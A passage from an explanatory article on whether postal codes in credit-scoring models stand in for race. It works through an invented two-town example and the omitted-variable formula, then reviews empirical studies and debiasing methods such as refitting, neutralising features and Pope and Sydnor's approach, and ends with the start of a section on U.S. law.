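| Savings-gap town: everyone | 9.6% | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Job-loss town: Black applicants | 9.6% | 6.6% | 9.0% |
| Job-loss town: white applicants | 9.6% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Job-loss town: everyone | 9.6% | 6.6% | 7.8% |

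Area A has 240 Black applicants and 160 white ones, so its default rate in the savings-gap town is:

(240 × 12% + 160 × 6%) ÷ 400 = 9.6%

The same calculation gives 6.6 per cent for B. A model that uses only the postal code therefore gives the same scores in both towns. It predicts an average default risk of 9.0 per cent for Black applicants and 7.3 per cent for white ones.

In the job-loss town, those predictions are correct. In the savings-gap town, the true default rates for the two races are 12 and 6 per cent, so the model captures only 1.7 points of the six-point difference.

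### The omitted-variable formula

The weight that a race-blind model gives to the postal code has two parts. Suppose an applicant's chance of default is:

chance of default = a + c × (1 if the applicant lives in A) + r × (1 if the applicant is Black)

Here a is the risk for a white applicant in B, c is the difference between the areas among people of the same race, and r is the difference between the races within the same area. Since 60 per cent of applicants in A are Black, the average risk there is a + c + 0.6r. In B it is a + 0.1r. The model cannot use race, so its weight for living in A is the difference between these averages:

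weight on the code = c + r × (0.6 − 0.1)

Under the omitted-variable formula, the weight equals the code's own effect plus the effect of race multiplied by the difference in racial makeup between the areas. The weight is 3 percentage points in both towns: 0 + 6 × 0.5 in the savings-gap town and 3 + 0 × 0.5 in the job-loss town.

Many other combinations produce the same weight, such as c = 2 and r = 2 (2 + 1) or c = −1 and r = 8 (−1 + 4). In the last case, both Black and white people in A default slightly less often than people of their own race in B, but the model still marks A down.

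When a model has other features, r is the difference between Black and white applicants who match on those features, and the racial gap between the areas is also measured among matching applicants. If the lender in the savings-gap town started recording savings, r would fall to zero and the postal code would lose its weight. The formula is only approximate in a logistic regression.

The "effect" of race in the formula includes every unrecorded difference between Black and white applicants in the same area, such as savings, so it does not mean that being Black makes anyone default. Similarly, c includes every unrecorded difference between applicants of the same race in different areas, whether or not the area caused it.

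### Who is misjudged in the savings-gap town

Suppose 15 per cent of applicants without savings default, compared with 3 per cent of those with savings. If 75 per cent of Black applicants and 25 per cent of white applicants have no savings, the two groups' default rates are 12 and 6 per cent, as before.

| Savings-gap town | Applicants | True risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area A, with savings | 180 | 3% | 9.6% |
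| Area A, without savings | 220 | 15% | 9.6% |
| Area B, with savings | 420 | 3% | 6.6% |
| Area B, without savings | 180 | 15% | 6.6% |

The model overstates risk most for the 180 people in A who have savings, predicting more than three times their true risk. The 120 of them who are white are in much the same position as Carolyn Cherry. But 80 per cent of the town's Black savers live in A (60 of 75), compared with 23 per cent of its white savers (120 of 525). Among equally safe applicants, the code therefore counts against Black people three and a half times as often.

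The 180 people in B without savings benefit most, because the model predicts less than half their true risk. Three-quarters of them are white.

Someone who looked only at racial averages could miss this. The model predicts an average risk of 9 per cent for Black applicants with savings, three times their true risk. It predicts the same average for Black applicants without savings, which is too low. Because 12 per cent of all Black applicants default, the model seems to benefit them as a group, but only those without savings benefit.

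### Refitting a model within one racial group

The most direct way to separate the two parts of the weight is race-neutral re-estimation, in which an analyst refits the model using borrowers of only one race and compares the new weights with the old ones. Among white applicants in the savings-gap town, the default rate is 6 per cent in both areas, so the code's weight falls from 3 points to zero. In the job-loss town, the weight stays at 3. If c and r were both 2, the weight would fall from 3 to 2, and a third of the original weight would have come from race.

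The analyst can instead include race in the equation and then remove its influence from the scores, as Pope and Sydnor propose. This method uses more data, but its simplest version assumes that the difference between the races is the same everywhere.

Both methods need reliable data on race. Even with such data, some postal codes have too few borrowers of one race to estimate their default rate precisely. If a code has 1,000 past borrowers and 1 per cent are Black, the analyst has data on only ten Black borrowers. If their true default rate is 7 per cent, the standard error of the estimate is about 8 percentage points.

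Another limit of the test is that it counts any unrecorded wealth gap between the races as race. Suppose instead that, in the savings-gap town, 55 per cent of each race in A and 30 per cent of each race in B have no savings. There are still 220 people without savings in A and 180 in B, and the areas' default rates are still 9.6 and 6.6 per cent. The lender still does not know who has savings, so the model misjudges the same number of people by the same amounts. But refitting the model within one race now leaves the weight at 3.

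Under this test, the code would therefore count as a stand-in for race in the original savings-gap town but not in the altered one, although the code stands in for savings in both. That distinction is reasonable for someone concerned about racial disparities, but it doesn't help the 180 people in A who have savings.

### A race-neutral test of a credit-bureau model

In 2010, Avery, Brevoort and Canner published a test of this kind using Federal Reserve data. They took 301,536 credit files that the bureau TransUnion held in June 2003 and checked which borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on an account in the next 18 months. They could get most people's race from Social Security records.

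The economists built their own model by following the industry's usual steps. TransUnion supplied 312 characteristics of each credit file, such as the number of months since the last late payment. The model had separate equations, each using about ten characteristics, for people with very few accounts, people with serious past problems and everyone else. The final score ranked people from 0 to 100, and each demographic group's average was generally within two points of its average on commercial scores.

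The economists then refitted the model in race-neutral ways, and the average score of every racial group changed by less than 0.2 points. Black borrowers' scores should have risen if the model's characteristics had been standing in for race at their expense. Rerunning the procedure to select characteristics again from all 312 also made little difference.

The same method did find a stand-in for age, so the result for race was not simply due to the test being unable to find one. When the economists refitted the model in age-neutral ways, young people's scores fell and older people's rose. The cause was the average age of a person's accounts, which predicted repayment better among people of the same age than among people of different ages. Its weight had been too small because it was standing in for age, and refitting raised the difference between the weights for account ages typical of people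 under 30 and of people over 62 from 0.72 to about 0.97.

None of the study's 312 characteristics was a location, so the study does not rule out that postal codes predict default because they stand in for race. It probably got its result because the characteristics were only weakly correlated with race. Few of the correlations were above 0.05, and the highest were close to 0.1. By the omitted-variable formula, a feature that is barely related to race can pick up little of the effect of race, however large that effect is. In the invented town, the correlation between living in A and being Black is 0.53, so a postal code can pick up much more of the effect.

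### Credit scores and the racial mix of ZIP codes

In *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied the VantageScore 3.0 scores of 497,949 people in North Carolina in March 2010. They did not know anyone's race, so they used the racial mix of each person's ZIP code instead.

They first approximated the secret formula with a linear regression. It predicted each person's score from 13 facts in the credit file, including the share of accounts always paid on time, the age of the oldest account and the number of recent applications for credit. These facts explained 74.8 per cent of the variation in scores. They then added the percentages of Black, Hispanic, Asian and other residents in the ZIP code to the regression.

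With the 13 facts held fixed, each additional percentage point of Black residents went with a score 0.22 points lower. The researchers compared a ZIP code that was 3.5 per cent Black with one that was 45.2 per cent Black:

(45.2 − 3.5) × 0.22 = 9.2 points

Nine points is small on a scale from 300 to 850, but it matters to someone just above a lender's cut-off. Using the racial mix of mortgage applicants instead of residents gave a difference of 8.7 points. Among people who already had a mortgage, the difference was between 4.3 and 4.7 points.

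VantageScore does not use ZIP codes, so the 9.2 points associated with living in a mostly Black ZIP code must come from parts of the credit file that the 13 facts describe badly or leave out. For example, the researchers could not calculate what share of their total credit limit people were using, so they counted heavily used accounts instead. If people in mostly Black ZIP codes tended to use more of their limits, some of that difference would show up as an effect of the ZIP code's racial mix.

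The result for Asian residents also suggests that a ZIP code's racial mix reflects more than the race of the person being scored. Each additional percentage point of Asian residents went with a score 1.08 points higher. If that difference came only from the borrower's own race, Asian borrowers would score 108 points above white borrowers with similar files, which is implausible. ZIP codes with more Asian residents probably differ from others in ways that also affect white and Black residents' files.

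Adding the racial percentages barely improved the regression, which still explained about 75 per cent of the variation.

Sandy and colleagues then tried to copy the race-neutral method without data on each person's race. They refitted the regression on 15,360 people in 71 ZIP codes where at least 97.1 per cent of mortgage applicants were white, and used the new weights to predict scores elsewhere.

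| Average predicted score | Original weights | Weights from nearly all-white ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|
| All ZIP codes | 690.2 | 691.2 |
| ZIP codes with the highest white share | 707.2 | 709.0 |
| ZIP codes with the highest Black share | 658.9 | 658.7 |
| ZIP codes with the highest Hispanic share | 667.8 | 668.0 |

If the facts in the credit file had been standing in for race, the new weights should have raised scores in the ZIP codes with the highest share of Black residents, but those scores hardly changed. This agrees with the study by Avery, Brevoort and Canner, although the evidence is weaker because some people in the 71 ZIP codes were not white.

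Both parts of the study concern a score that leaves out ZIP codes, and the outcome is the score, not whether people repaid, so they cannot show why a ZIP code predicts default. The refitting method also would not work for a model with a separate weight for each ZIP code, because a model fitted to 71 ZIP codes has no weights for the rest.

### The dispute over credit card limits

Lenders may use location in their own decisions even when bureau scores do not. In *Credit Card Redlining*, Cohen-Cole (2008) asked whether people in Black neighbourhoods could borrow less than people elsewhere with the same credit score. He used a national sample of credit files that included the small census area where each person lived. For each person, he added up the limits on cards and similar accounts and calculated how much of the total was unused.

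Cohen-Cole found that people in Black neighbourhoods had less credit available than people with the same score in white ones. The estimated difference between a neighbourhood that was 80 per cent white and one that was 80 per cent Black was $7,357. Cohen-Cole concluded that lenders probably used a race variable somewhere in their decisions. That would be illegal, and it is a much stronger claim than saying they used postal codes.

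Brevoort (2011) obtained the same data and disputed this in *Credit Card Redlining Revisited*. The original study's method of calculating unused credit had dropped people with no cards, and its method of defining neighbourhoods had dropped more than 40,000 people, mostly in rural areas or near large bodies of water. In an earlier version of the paper, Brevoort estimated that these choices and other data problems had increased the study's main result by more than 25 per cent.

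The estimate changed more when Brevoort held average neighbourhood income fixed. The $7,357 disadvantage in the mostly Black neighbourhood became a statistically insignificant advantage of $207. Lenders gave less credit in poorer neighbourhoods, which were more often mostly Black, so leaving out income made the racial mix seem to matter.

Brevoort's result is strong evidence against Cohen-Cole's claim that lenders used race, but it does not show that they ignored location. If a card issuer cut limits in every poor neighbourhood, people in Black neighbourhoods would have lower limits on average, and the difference would disappear when the analyst held neighbourhood income fixed. The data lacked each person's own income, which card issuers ask for. Neighbourhood income may therefore have been related to credit limits because lenders used it, or only because it indicated what the applicants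 earned.

Cohen-Cole recognised that a lender using something like the local crime rate could appear to be using race. The paper tried to rule this out by holding many facts about each neighbourhood fixed. In the comments on *Modern Redlining in Historical Context*, a 2010 Credit Slips blog post, a reader with more than 15 years in the credit card industry said they had seen no redlining. Cohen-Cole asked whether the reader meant that lenders did not use race or that they did not use location at all.

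Brevoort also argued that this method could not settle the question. A person's total limit depends partly on how many cards they want. Credit scores also depend on credit limits, so two people with the same score but different limits must differ elsewhere in their files, such as in past late payments, and those differences are related to neighbourhood racial mix. Brevoort concluded that whether card issuers redlined remained an open question. Cohen-Cole's published version (2011), in the same journal issue as Brevoort's reply, still reported large differences between Black and white areas.

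### What happens when borrowers move

If local conditions cause default, a person's risk should change when they move. Suppose 12 per cent of people in one region have a debt in collection, compared with 6 per cent in another. If local conditions are responsible, the rate among people who move from the first region to the second should gradually fall towards 6 per cent. If the cause is something people bring with them, the movers' rate should stay close to 12 per cent.

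*What Determines Consumer Financial Distress?* (Keys, Mahoney and Yang, 2023) made this comparison using American credit reports. For debts in collection and for default, people who moved became only slightly more like their new neighbours. The researchers concluded that local economic conditions and state laws were not the main cause of regional differences in these problems, and thought that characteristics of the people themselves, such as financial literacy and attitudes to risk, mattered more.

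This is evidence against using the job-loss town as a general model of why places differ. A factory closure can still cause defaults nearby, but most of the lasting difference between regions seems to come from who lives there. The study compared regions, so its result may not hold for ZIP codes within one city.

These results also don't mean that race explains the differences. The characteristics that people take with them when they move may vary among people of the same race. If so, a postal code would predict default even in a model that accounted for race, although moving would do little to change anyone's risk.

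*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) traced some of these characteristics to childhood. The researchers linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million Americans, so they could compare people by race, parents' income and the county where they grew up. Opportunity Insights, a research group, published an earlier version in 2025.

The researchers compared children who had moved at different ages. For each extra year a child spent in a place where people were 1 percentage point less likely to fall 90 days behind on a bill, the child's own chance of doing so as an adult fell by 0.02 points. At that rate, ten more years would remove about a fifth of the difference between the places. They estimate that childhood surroundings account for at least 52 per cent of the differences between people from different hometowns. The results were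 similar when they compared siblings, which helps to rule out the explanation that more careful families had moved earlier.

The two studies are compatible because Keys and co-authors studied people who moved as adults. Where someone lives now may have little effect on whether they repay, while where they grew up has a larger one. A current address can still predict default if many people live near where they grew up.

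Default rates also vary by hometown among people of the same race. Among white people from low-income families, 64 per cent of those who grew up in Indianapolis had fallen at least 90 days behind on a bill, compared with 33 per cent of those from Brooklyn. Race cannot explain this difference, which suggests that c in the omitted-variable formula is often more than zero, at least for large areas. A current ZIP code is only an indirect measure of where someone grew up, and the study did not test how well current ZIP codes predict default among people of the same race.

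The difference in repayment rates between Black and white people also varies from place to place. White people in Norfolk County, Massachusetts, and DuPage County, Illinois, had similar repayment rates, but the rate for Black people was 32 percentage points higher in Norfolk than in DuPage. If an analyst refitted a model using only white people from these counties, location would appear to make almost no difference, whereas it would appear to make a large difference if the analyst used only Black people. The result of race-neutral re-estimation can therefore depend on which group the analyst uses.

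### Black and white borrowers with the same score

A postal code can predict default by standing in for race only if Black and white borrowers still default at different rates after the lender has accounted for the rest of the file. If they don't, none of the code's weight in the score comes from standing in for race, however segregated the city is.

Bakker and colleagues found large differences between racial groups with the same credit score. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a VantageScore 4.0 score of 650, 61 per cent of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a bill in the next four years, compared with 47 per cent of white people and 39 per cent of Asian people. The score therefore understated the average difference in risk between the groups, as the race-blind model did in the savings-gap town.

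These figures include unpaid bills as well as loan defaults. Among young adults, the most common serious delinquencies were unpaid phone, electricity and similar bills, followed by medical bills. The difference for a particular type of loan could be smaller. Bakker and colleagues cite other researchers who found that Black mortgage borrowers fell behind more often than white borrowers with similar scores, but they also cite a 2024 study by Blattner and Nelson that found no such pattern among mortgage applicants.

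In 2022, VantageScore estimated race from ZIP codes and reached the opposite conclusion about the same score. Bakker and colleagues reproduced its result and found that this method accounted for most of the difference between the studies. The disparity appeared when they used the race that people had reported to the census. Estimates from ZIP codes hide the differences between Black and white neighbours that distinguish the savings-gap town from the job-loss town.

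Asking applicants about their finances would probably not remove all of the difference. By age 30, 73 per cent of Black people had recently fallen at least 90 days behind on a bill, compared with 36 per cent of white people. The two groups were about 16 points apart in the national income ranking, and the delinquency rate was 0.35 percentage points lower for each point higher in the ranking. Income could therefore explain only about 5.5 points of the 37-point gap in delinquency. Even with detailed information on wealth as well, the researchers could explain at most about a third of the differences between races, family backgrounds and hometowns.

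They consider these figures upper limits, because people with higher incomes probably also have other advantages that help them repay. A parent's credit score, which lenders normally don't know, explained about a third of the differences on its own. The savings-gap town is therefore too simple a model of American lending. Once a lender there recorded savings, the postal code would add nothing to its predictions, but an American lender that recorded income and wealth would probably still have an r above zero.

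This is consistent with Avery, Brevoort and Canner's finding that refitting a bureau model barely changed scores. Black and white borrowers with the same file can default at different rates even if no single item in the file is correlated with race strongly enough to capture much of the difference. A postal code is much more strongly correlated with race, so adding one could bring some of that difference into the score.

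A rough estimate is that the gap between the average scores of Black and white people would grow by about nine points if a lender added a postal code that predicted default only because it was related to race. Bakker and colleagues calculate that the gap would grow from about 100 points to 130 if the score could use everything race predicts about repayment. In the savings-gap town, such a postal code brought 1.7 points of a six-point racial difference into the predictions, or 29 per cent, and the same share of 30 points is about nine. The gap would grow by more in cities more segregated by postal code than the invented town, and by less in cities that are less segregated.

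## What happens to scores when the postal code is removed

If adding a postal code widens the gap between Black and white people's average scores, removing it should narrow the gap. How far it narrows depends on what else the lender knows. Lenders usually refit the model after dropping the postal code, and the remaining features then reproduce part of its effect on scores.

### How other features take up the signal

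Many facts in a loan file depend on the applicant's address. Home values vary by neighbourhood, and a more expensive home usually means a larger loan. People tend to bank near where they live and to have gone to school near where they grew up. Income and credit history are less closely tied to the address, but people with similar incomes often live near each other. Widespread local job losses also leave late payments in many residents' files.

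In the invented town, 400 applicants live in area A, where 9.6 per cent default, and 600 live in B, where 6.6 per cent do. Suppose that half of all applicants have cheap homes. Of these 500 people, 350 live in A, compared with only 50 of the 500 with expensive homes. Within each area, home value has nothing to do with race or default. A model that has the postal code therefore gives home value no weight. If the lender deletes the code and refits the model, the weight becomes:

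weight on a cheap home = 3 × (350/500 − 50/500) = 1.8 percentage points

Bank branches can do the same. Suppose 90 per cent of people in each area use the local branch, whatever their race or the value of their home. The table gives the results for models with different information. The results are the same in the savings-gap town, where race predicts default and place does not, and in the job-loss town, where place predicts default and race does not.

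| What the model knows | AUC | Black–white gap in average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Postal code | 0.550 | 1.71 points |
| Home value and bank branch | 0.546 | 1.22 points |
| Bank branch | 0.540 | 1.08 points |
| Home value | 0.531 | 0.64 points |
| None of these | 0.500 | 0 points |

Home value alone brings back 38 per cent of the gap the postal code produced, and adding branch raises that to 71 per cent. A file with dozens of such features could bring back nearly all of it.

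Refitting also lowers the predicted risk for the 50 people in A with expensive homes from 9.6 to 6.9 per cent. It raises the predicted risk for the 150 people in B with cheap homes from 6.6 to 8.7 per cent, because their homes resemble those in A.

### Recovering race and recovering risk

A feature that replaces the postal code may carry information about an applicant's race or about the risk that correlates with race. In the savings-gap town, home value and bank branch are proxies for race. They predict default there only because they indicate who lives in A, and so who is likely to be Black.

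A model that relies less on race can produce a larger racial gap in its predictions. Suppose the lender in that town drops the postal code and asks for bank balances instead. It now correctly predicts a 3 per cent risk for people with savings and 15 per cent for people without, and the AUC rises to 0.70. The gap between the average predictions for Black and white applicants also rises, from 1.7 percentage points to 6, because fewer Black applicants have savings. But Black and white applicants with savings get the same prediction, and living in A no longer raises it.

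Gillis used Boston mortgage applications to predict whether applicants were older than the local median and whether they were married, leaving out the attribute itself each time. The AUCs were 0.84 for age and 0.90 for marital status. These results show that the applications contain information about protected attributes, but not that a credit model would use it. Gillis acknowledges that if race matters only because it indicates something else, such as wealth, a race-blind model will use signs of wealth without needing to infer anyone's race.

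She concludes that the loan file identified Black borrowers more accurately than the ZIP code did, and describes the file's curve as higher almost throughout. But the article gives an AUC of 0.86 for ZIP areas and 0.79 for the file, which would mean the opposite, so the two numbers were probably swapped. The Boston data also include facts about the neighbourhood, so location may account for some of the file's accuracy in identifying race.

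### Gillis's simulated defaults

The Boston data cover about 3,000 mortgage applications from 1990, with roughly 40 usable variables. They record whether the lender approved each loan but not whether the borrower repaid, so Gillis simulated the defaults. She fitted a model of lenders' rejections that left out race, and adjusted its predictions until the overall default rate matched the rate in real mortgage data. She then drew a simulated outcome for each applicant, trained a machine-learning model on 2,000 of them and tested it on another 2,000.

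*Big Data and Discrimination*, which introduced the simulation, compared three versions of the lender's model. The first used race, the second left it out, and the third also left out the ten variables most correlated with race. Removing race barely changed the gaps between white, Black and Hispanic applicants. Removing the ten variables as well narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Gillis later got the same result when she compared white applicants with all minority applicants.

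The first finding follows largely from the design of the simulation. The simulated defaults depend on the contents of the file and not directly on race, so knowing a borrower's race could not improve the lender's predictions once it had the file. The result would have been much the same even if real borrowers' race predicted a great deal that their files did not.

The second finding is more informative, because the variables removed from the lender's model did affect the simulated defaults. The remaining variables still held enough of the same information to keep the groups' predictions apart. But Gillis did not remove the postal code on its own, and she notes that the gap narrowed partly because predictions bunched together when the model had fewer variables.

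Using rejections to simulate defaults creates another problem. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) shows with real mortgage data that a model trained to copy biased lending decisions can reproduce the bias without a race field by changing the weights on other features. Munnell and co-authors, who studied the same Boston applications in the 1990s, found that lenders rejected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants with similar files. Some of that difference may have passed into the simulated defaults and made the racial gaps harder to remove.

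### Real defaults in American mortgages

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted real defaults on American mortgages using both traditional models and machine learning. They considered two explanations for why a more powerful model might affect racial groups differently.

One explanation is flexibility, meaning the model describes risk more accurately. Suppose that default becomes much more likely once debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income. A traditional model might spread that increase evenly over all levels of debt, while a decision tree can find the threshold. If Black borrowers are more likely to be above it, their average predicted risk rises, even though the model has learned nothing about race. The other is triangulation, in which the model combines features in a way that identifies race.

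Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. Fuster and colleagues then used an economic model of the mortgage market to estimate what lenders would charge. Differences in interest rates grew between and within racial groups, mainly because of the machine-learning models' flexibility. According to Gillis's summary of the results, more people got loans and the racial gap in approvals narrowed slightly, but the gap in interest rates widened. The study used real defaults but simulated the approvals and interest rates.

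*Big Data and Discrimination* cites an earlier version of the study as evidence that excluding race also has little effect in data on real defaults. Together with the result on flexibility, this suggests that mortgage models mostly detect risk rather than race. This may be less true of other loans, because mortgage borrowers have already passed a lender's checks and lenders know more about them than about credit card applicants.

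Fuster and colleagues tested a change of method, not the removal of location. A direct test would need real repayment records and borrowers' own reports of their race. It would fit the same model with and without the postal code, then compare accuracy and racial gaps on new borrowers. Kündig and Sigrist measured the effect of location on accuracy but not on racial gaps, as did Fang. Gillis measured racial gaps, but with simulated defaults.

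### Dropping the code

The simplest policy is to delete the postal code and refit the model. This requires no data on race, and anyone who can see the list of features can check that the lender has done it. The model loses some accuracy, but the loss would have been small in Kündig and Sigrist's mortgage data, where a fixed effect for each three-digit ZIP area added only 0.0026 to the AUC. The main objection is that the refitted model picks up the same signal from other features.

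A lender can prevent new substitution by keeping the fitted model and entering the same postal code value for every applicant. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, call this "neutralizing" a feature. In the invented town, a model with both the postal code and home value puts all the weight on the code. If the lender enters the town's average for everyone, each applicant gets a predicted risk of 7.8 per cent and the racial gap disappears. Home value doesn't get the 1.8 points that refitting would have given it.

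Hurlin and colleagues tested this on gender, using data on retail borrowers. Most of the models they tried showed no statistically significant unfairness when they left gender out, but some of the more complex ones did. Neutralising a single feature was sometimes enough to remove the unfairness while preserving overall accuracy, and it did better than methods that involved refitting. Some of the features responsible were only weakly correlated with gender or default, so a lender that screened for strong correlations would have missed them.

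It is unclear whether neutralising would work as well for race and postal codes. If the original model had split the signal between the code and home value, the part assigned to home value would remain.

### Measuring the cause directly

Skanderson and Ritter advised lenders to replace location with the economic condition it stands for. The lender decides what that condition might be, adds data on it to the model, and checks whether the postal code still improves predictions. If it does not, the lender drops the code.

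The result depends on whether the new measure describes the area or the applicant. In a town with two areas, the local unemployment rate has only two values, so it identifies an applicant's area just as the postal code does. The model would still take 3 points off the scores of people in A, even in the savings-gap town, where unemployment might have no connection with default. With hundreds of areas, using the unemployment rate has a different effect from using the postal code, because the model also lowers scores in mostly white areas with high unemployment and doesn't lower them in mostly Black areas with low unemployment. But an applicant's score still depends partly on how many of their neighbours are unemployed.

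Asking each applicant about their job avoids this. Suppose that in the job-loss town 20 per cent of people in A and 5 per cent in B are out of work, whatever their race. Of those without jobs, 25.6 per cent default, compared with 5.6 per cent of those with jobs. These figures produce the same default rates as before, 9.6 per cent in A and 6.6 per cent in B. A lender that knows who has a job can drop the code without losing accuracy, and its predictions improve:

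| Job-loss town | Applicants | With the postal code | With employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area A, in work | 320 | 9.6% | 5.6% |
| Area A, out of work | 80 | 9.6% | 25.6% |
| Area B, in work | 570 | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Area B, out of work | 30 | 6.6% | 25.6% |

The average gap between Black and white applicants is still 1.7 points, because more Black applicants have lost their jobs. But the 320 people in A who are still working no longer lose points because others in A are out of work.

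Collecting and verifying this information costs the lender money, and an applicant's job may be gone next year. Gillis's main objection is that nobody has a complete list of the causes of default. She points to research on small loans in poorer countries, where people may default less if they have to repay in public. Bartlett and co-authors' list doesn't include that cause. Lenders also rarely observe wealth and would have to estimate it from other facts, some of which might be proxies too.

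### Testing features one at a time

A lender can test every feature, rather than just the postal code, and remove those too closely related to race. The crudest way is to rank features by their correlation with race and drop the highest, as Gillis did with the top ten. This removes features even if they help predict repayment.

Upstart's test takes default into account and turns the result into a "normalized proxy score". A low score means the feature is likely a proxy. If the score were simply a feature's predictive power within one demographic group divided by its predictive power among all applicants, the postal code would score 0 in the savings-gap town and 1 in the job-loss town. If place and race each contributed 2 points to the difference in risk, as in the earlier example, the postal code would score two-thirds.

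Upstart uses applicants' first names as an example. A model might find that people called James and Mary default more often than people called Michael and Jessica. The first pair of names was popular in the 1950s and the second in the 1990s, so the names indicate age. They don't predict default among people of the same age. Upstart runs the test separately from the model, so the test can catch a proxy that the model doesn't use yet but might start using when the lender refits it.

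Bartlett and co-authors' stricter test gives different answers depending on how the analyst carries it out. In Gillis's version, the analyst checks whether the part of a feature that does not predict default is correlated with race. The postal code fails this check in both towns, because A is mostly Black and living there is only weakly related to default. In Hurlin and colleagues' version, the analyst predicts default from the feature, then checks whether the errors are correlated with race. The postal code passes this check in the job-loss town but fails it in the savings-gap town. A coin toss used as a feature would also fail there, because any feature that leaves the racial difference in default unexplained has errors that are correlated with race.

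The main objection to all of these tests is that they examine features one at a time. Home value and bank branch together indicated who lived in area A better than either did alone, and a model with hundreds of features has far more combinations. Gillis's simulation illustrates the problem, since removing the ten features most correlated with race did not eliminate the racial gaps. The tests also require data on race.

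### Pope and Sydnor's method

Pope and Sydnor's method, published in 2011, keeps the postal code but is meant to remove the part of its weight that comes from race. The lender first fits the model with race included. When scoring applicants, it then replaces each person's race with the population average.

In the savings-gap town, the fitted model would be:

chance of default = 6% + 0 × (1 if in A) + 6 × (1 if Black)

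The code's weight is zero because people of the same race default equally often in both areas. Since 30 per cent of applicants are Black, the lender enters 0.3 for everyone:

predicted risk = 6 + 0 + 6 × 0.3 = 7.8%

Everyone in A and B gets this prediction, and the average matches the town's true default rate. In the job-loss town, the method gives race no weight and leaves the code's 3 points unchanged. The table also includes the mixed case, in which place and race each contribute 2 points.

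| | Race-blind model: A | Race-blind model: B | Pope and Sydnor: A | Pope and Sydnor: B | Remaining Black–white gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings-gap town | 9.6% | 6.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0 points |
| Mixed case | 9.6% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 7.0% | 1.14 points |
| Job-loss town | 9.6% | 6.6% | 9.6% | 6.6% | 1.71 points |

The method also keeps other variables from standing in for the postal code. If the lender in the savings-gap town also had data on home value and bank branch, the weights on those variables would fall to zero for the same reason. If the lender had just deleted the postal code, they could have replaced it in the score.

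The model loses the accuracy that came from race. In the savings-gap town, the AUC falls from 0.55 to 0.50, and applicants with savings get the same prediction as those without. The method stops the model from using the likelihood that an applicant is Black to predict whether they have savings, but it adds no information about who has them.

For a lender without race data, estimating race from the postal code alone would not help. Everyone in A would have a 60 per cent chance of being Black and everyone in B a 10 per cent chance. Because the estimate would vary only with the code, the model could not divide the 3 points between race and postal code. Adding surnames to the estimate can separate the two, provided that the estimated probabilities are accurate in each area and that a surname reveals nothing else about repayment.

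The same difficulty arises with true race if an area contains only one racial group. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (Lam, 2024) gives the example of historically Black colleges. Very few white people attend them, so a model cannot separate the effect of the college from that of race. Lam would remove or replace such values and keep the rest of the feature.

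Lam proposes a variant that scores everyone as if they were white. In the savings-gap town, this predicts a risk of 6 per cent for everyone. The ranking is the same as with the average, but a lender that set its interest rates by this figure would lose money, because 7.8 per cent default. The choice between the average and Lam's variant matters more if the postal code's weight differs between races, since the variant applies the pattern found among white borrowers to everyone.

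All these versions give the same score to two people who differ only in race, but they use race to build the model, which American law may prohibit.

### Searching for a fairer model

A lender can also look for a model that is about as accurate but has smaller racial gaps. It builds many models with different features and settings, then measures the accuracy and racial gap of each on borrowers it did not use for fitting. It discards every model that another one beats on both measures and chooses from those that remain. The lender needs race data to measure the gaps but not as an input to the models.

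The search can succeed because very different models often predict almost equally well. In the invented town, replacing the postal code with home value and bank branch lowers the AUC by 0.004 and the racial gap by 29 per cent. Hurlin and colleagues found that the settings that control how a model learns strongly affected its fairness between men and women. Lenders usually choose these settings for accuracy, and a lender that never compared them for fairness could end up with an avoidable gap.

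Building and testing the models takes staff and computing time. The model with the smallest gap may also have come out ahead by chance. In a test on 300 Black and 700 white applicants, with about 80 per cent approved, the standard error of the gap in approval rates is about 2.8 percentage points. The lender should therefore test its final choice again on new borrowers.

Deciding how much accuracy to give up is harder. A lender that insists on the same accuracy may find no acceptable model without the postal code, because a postal code that predicts default at all improves accuracy slightly. If the lender will accept a small loss of accuracy, someone has to set the limit. Even a loss as small as the one in Kündig and Sigrist's data could be expensive for a large lender.

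### Whether removing the code is pointless

Removing a postal code can still narrow the gap, because the remaining variables are often incomplete substitutes that bring back only part of it. Gillis's simulation supports this, since the gap shrank when she removed the ten variables, though the defaults were simulated and some of the narrowing came from bunching.

Whether bunching helps borrowers depends on how the lender uses the predictions. If the lender sets interest rates by predicted risk, bunching makes the rates that Black and white borrowers pay more similar. If it lends to the 80 per cent of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, approvals depend only on how applicants rank, so bunching that keeps the same ranking doesn't change who is approved.

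The benefit would probably be modest. The earlier rough estimate was that a postal code standing in for race would add about nine points to a gap of about 100 between Black and white people's average scores. Removing it from a lender's model would narrow the gap by at most those nine points in a city as segregated as the invented town, and by less if other features carried the same information about race.

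Another argument for removing the postal code, independent of the racial gap, is that people should not pay more for credit because their neighbours failed to repay. If a lender deletes the code and all the data it looked up using the code, it no longer uses the default record of an applicant's area, so two applicants whose files differ only in address get the same score.

But the lender may still judge people by others who resemble them. The 150 people in B with cheap homes paid more after the code was removed, because of defaults in an area where they did not live. If the lender replaced the area's default rate with the rate at the applicant's bank branch, it would still be using the records of many of the same neighbours.

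## How the law treats postal codes in credit decisions

No U.S. federal law bans postal codes from credit scores. The Montgomery Ward decree bound only that company, and Carolyn Cherry lost because her evidence was insufficient, not because the court approved of Amoco's ratings. Whether a lender may use a postal code depends on the type of loan, the state, and sometimes the lender's reason for choosing it.

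### Two lenders with the same model

Suppose two lenders, Alder and Birch, operate in the invented town, where 80 per cent of Black applicants and 23 per cent of white applicants live in area A. Each adds the past default rate of the applicant's postal code to its model. Alder's analysts add it because it improves their predictions, and never think about race. Birch's managers believe that Black applicants are worse risks, know that they are not allowed to use race, and add the rate because it tracks race. The two models have the same weights, so each applicant gets the same score from both lenders.

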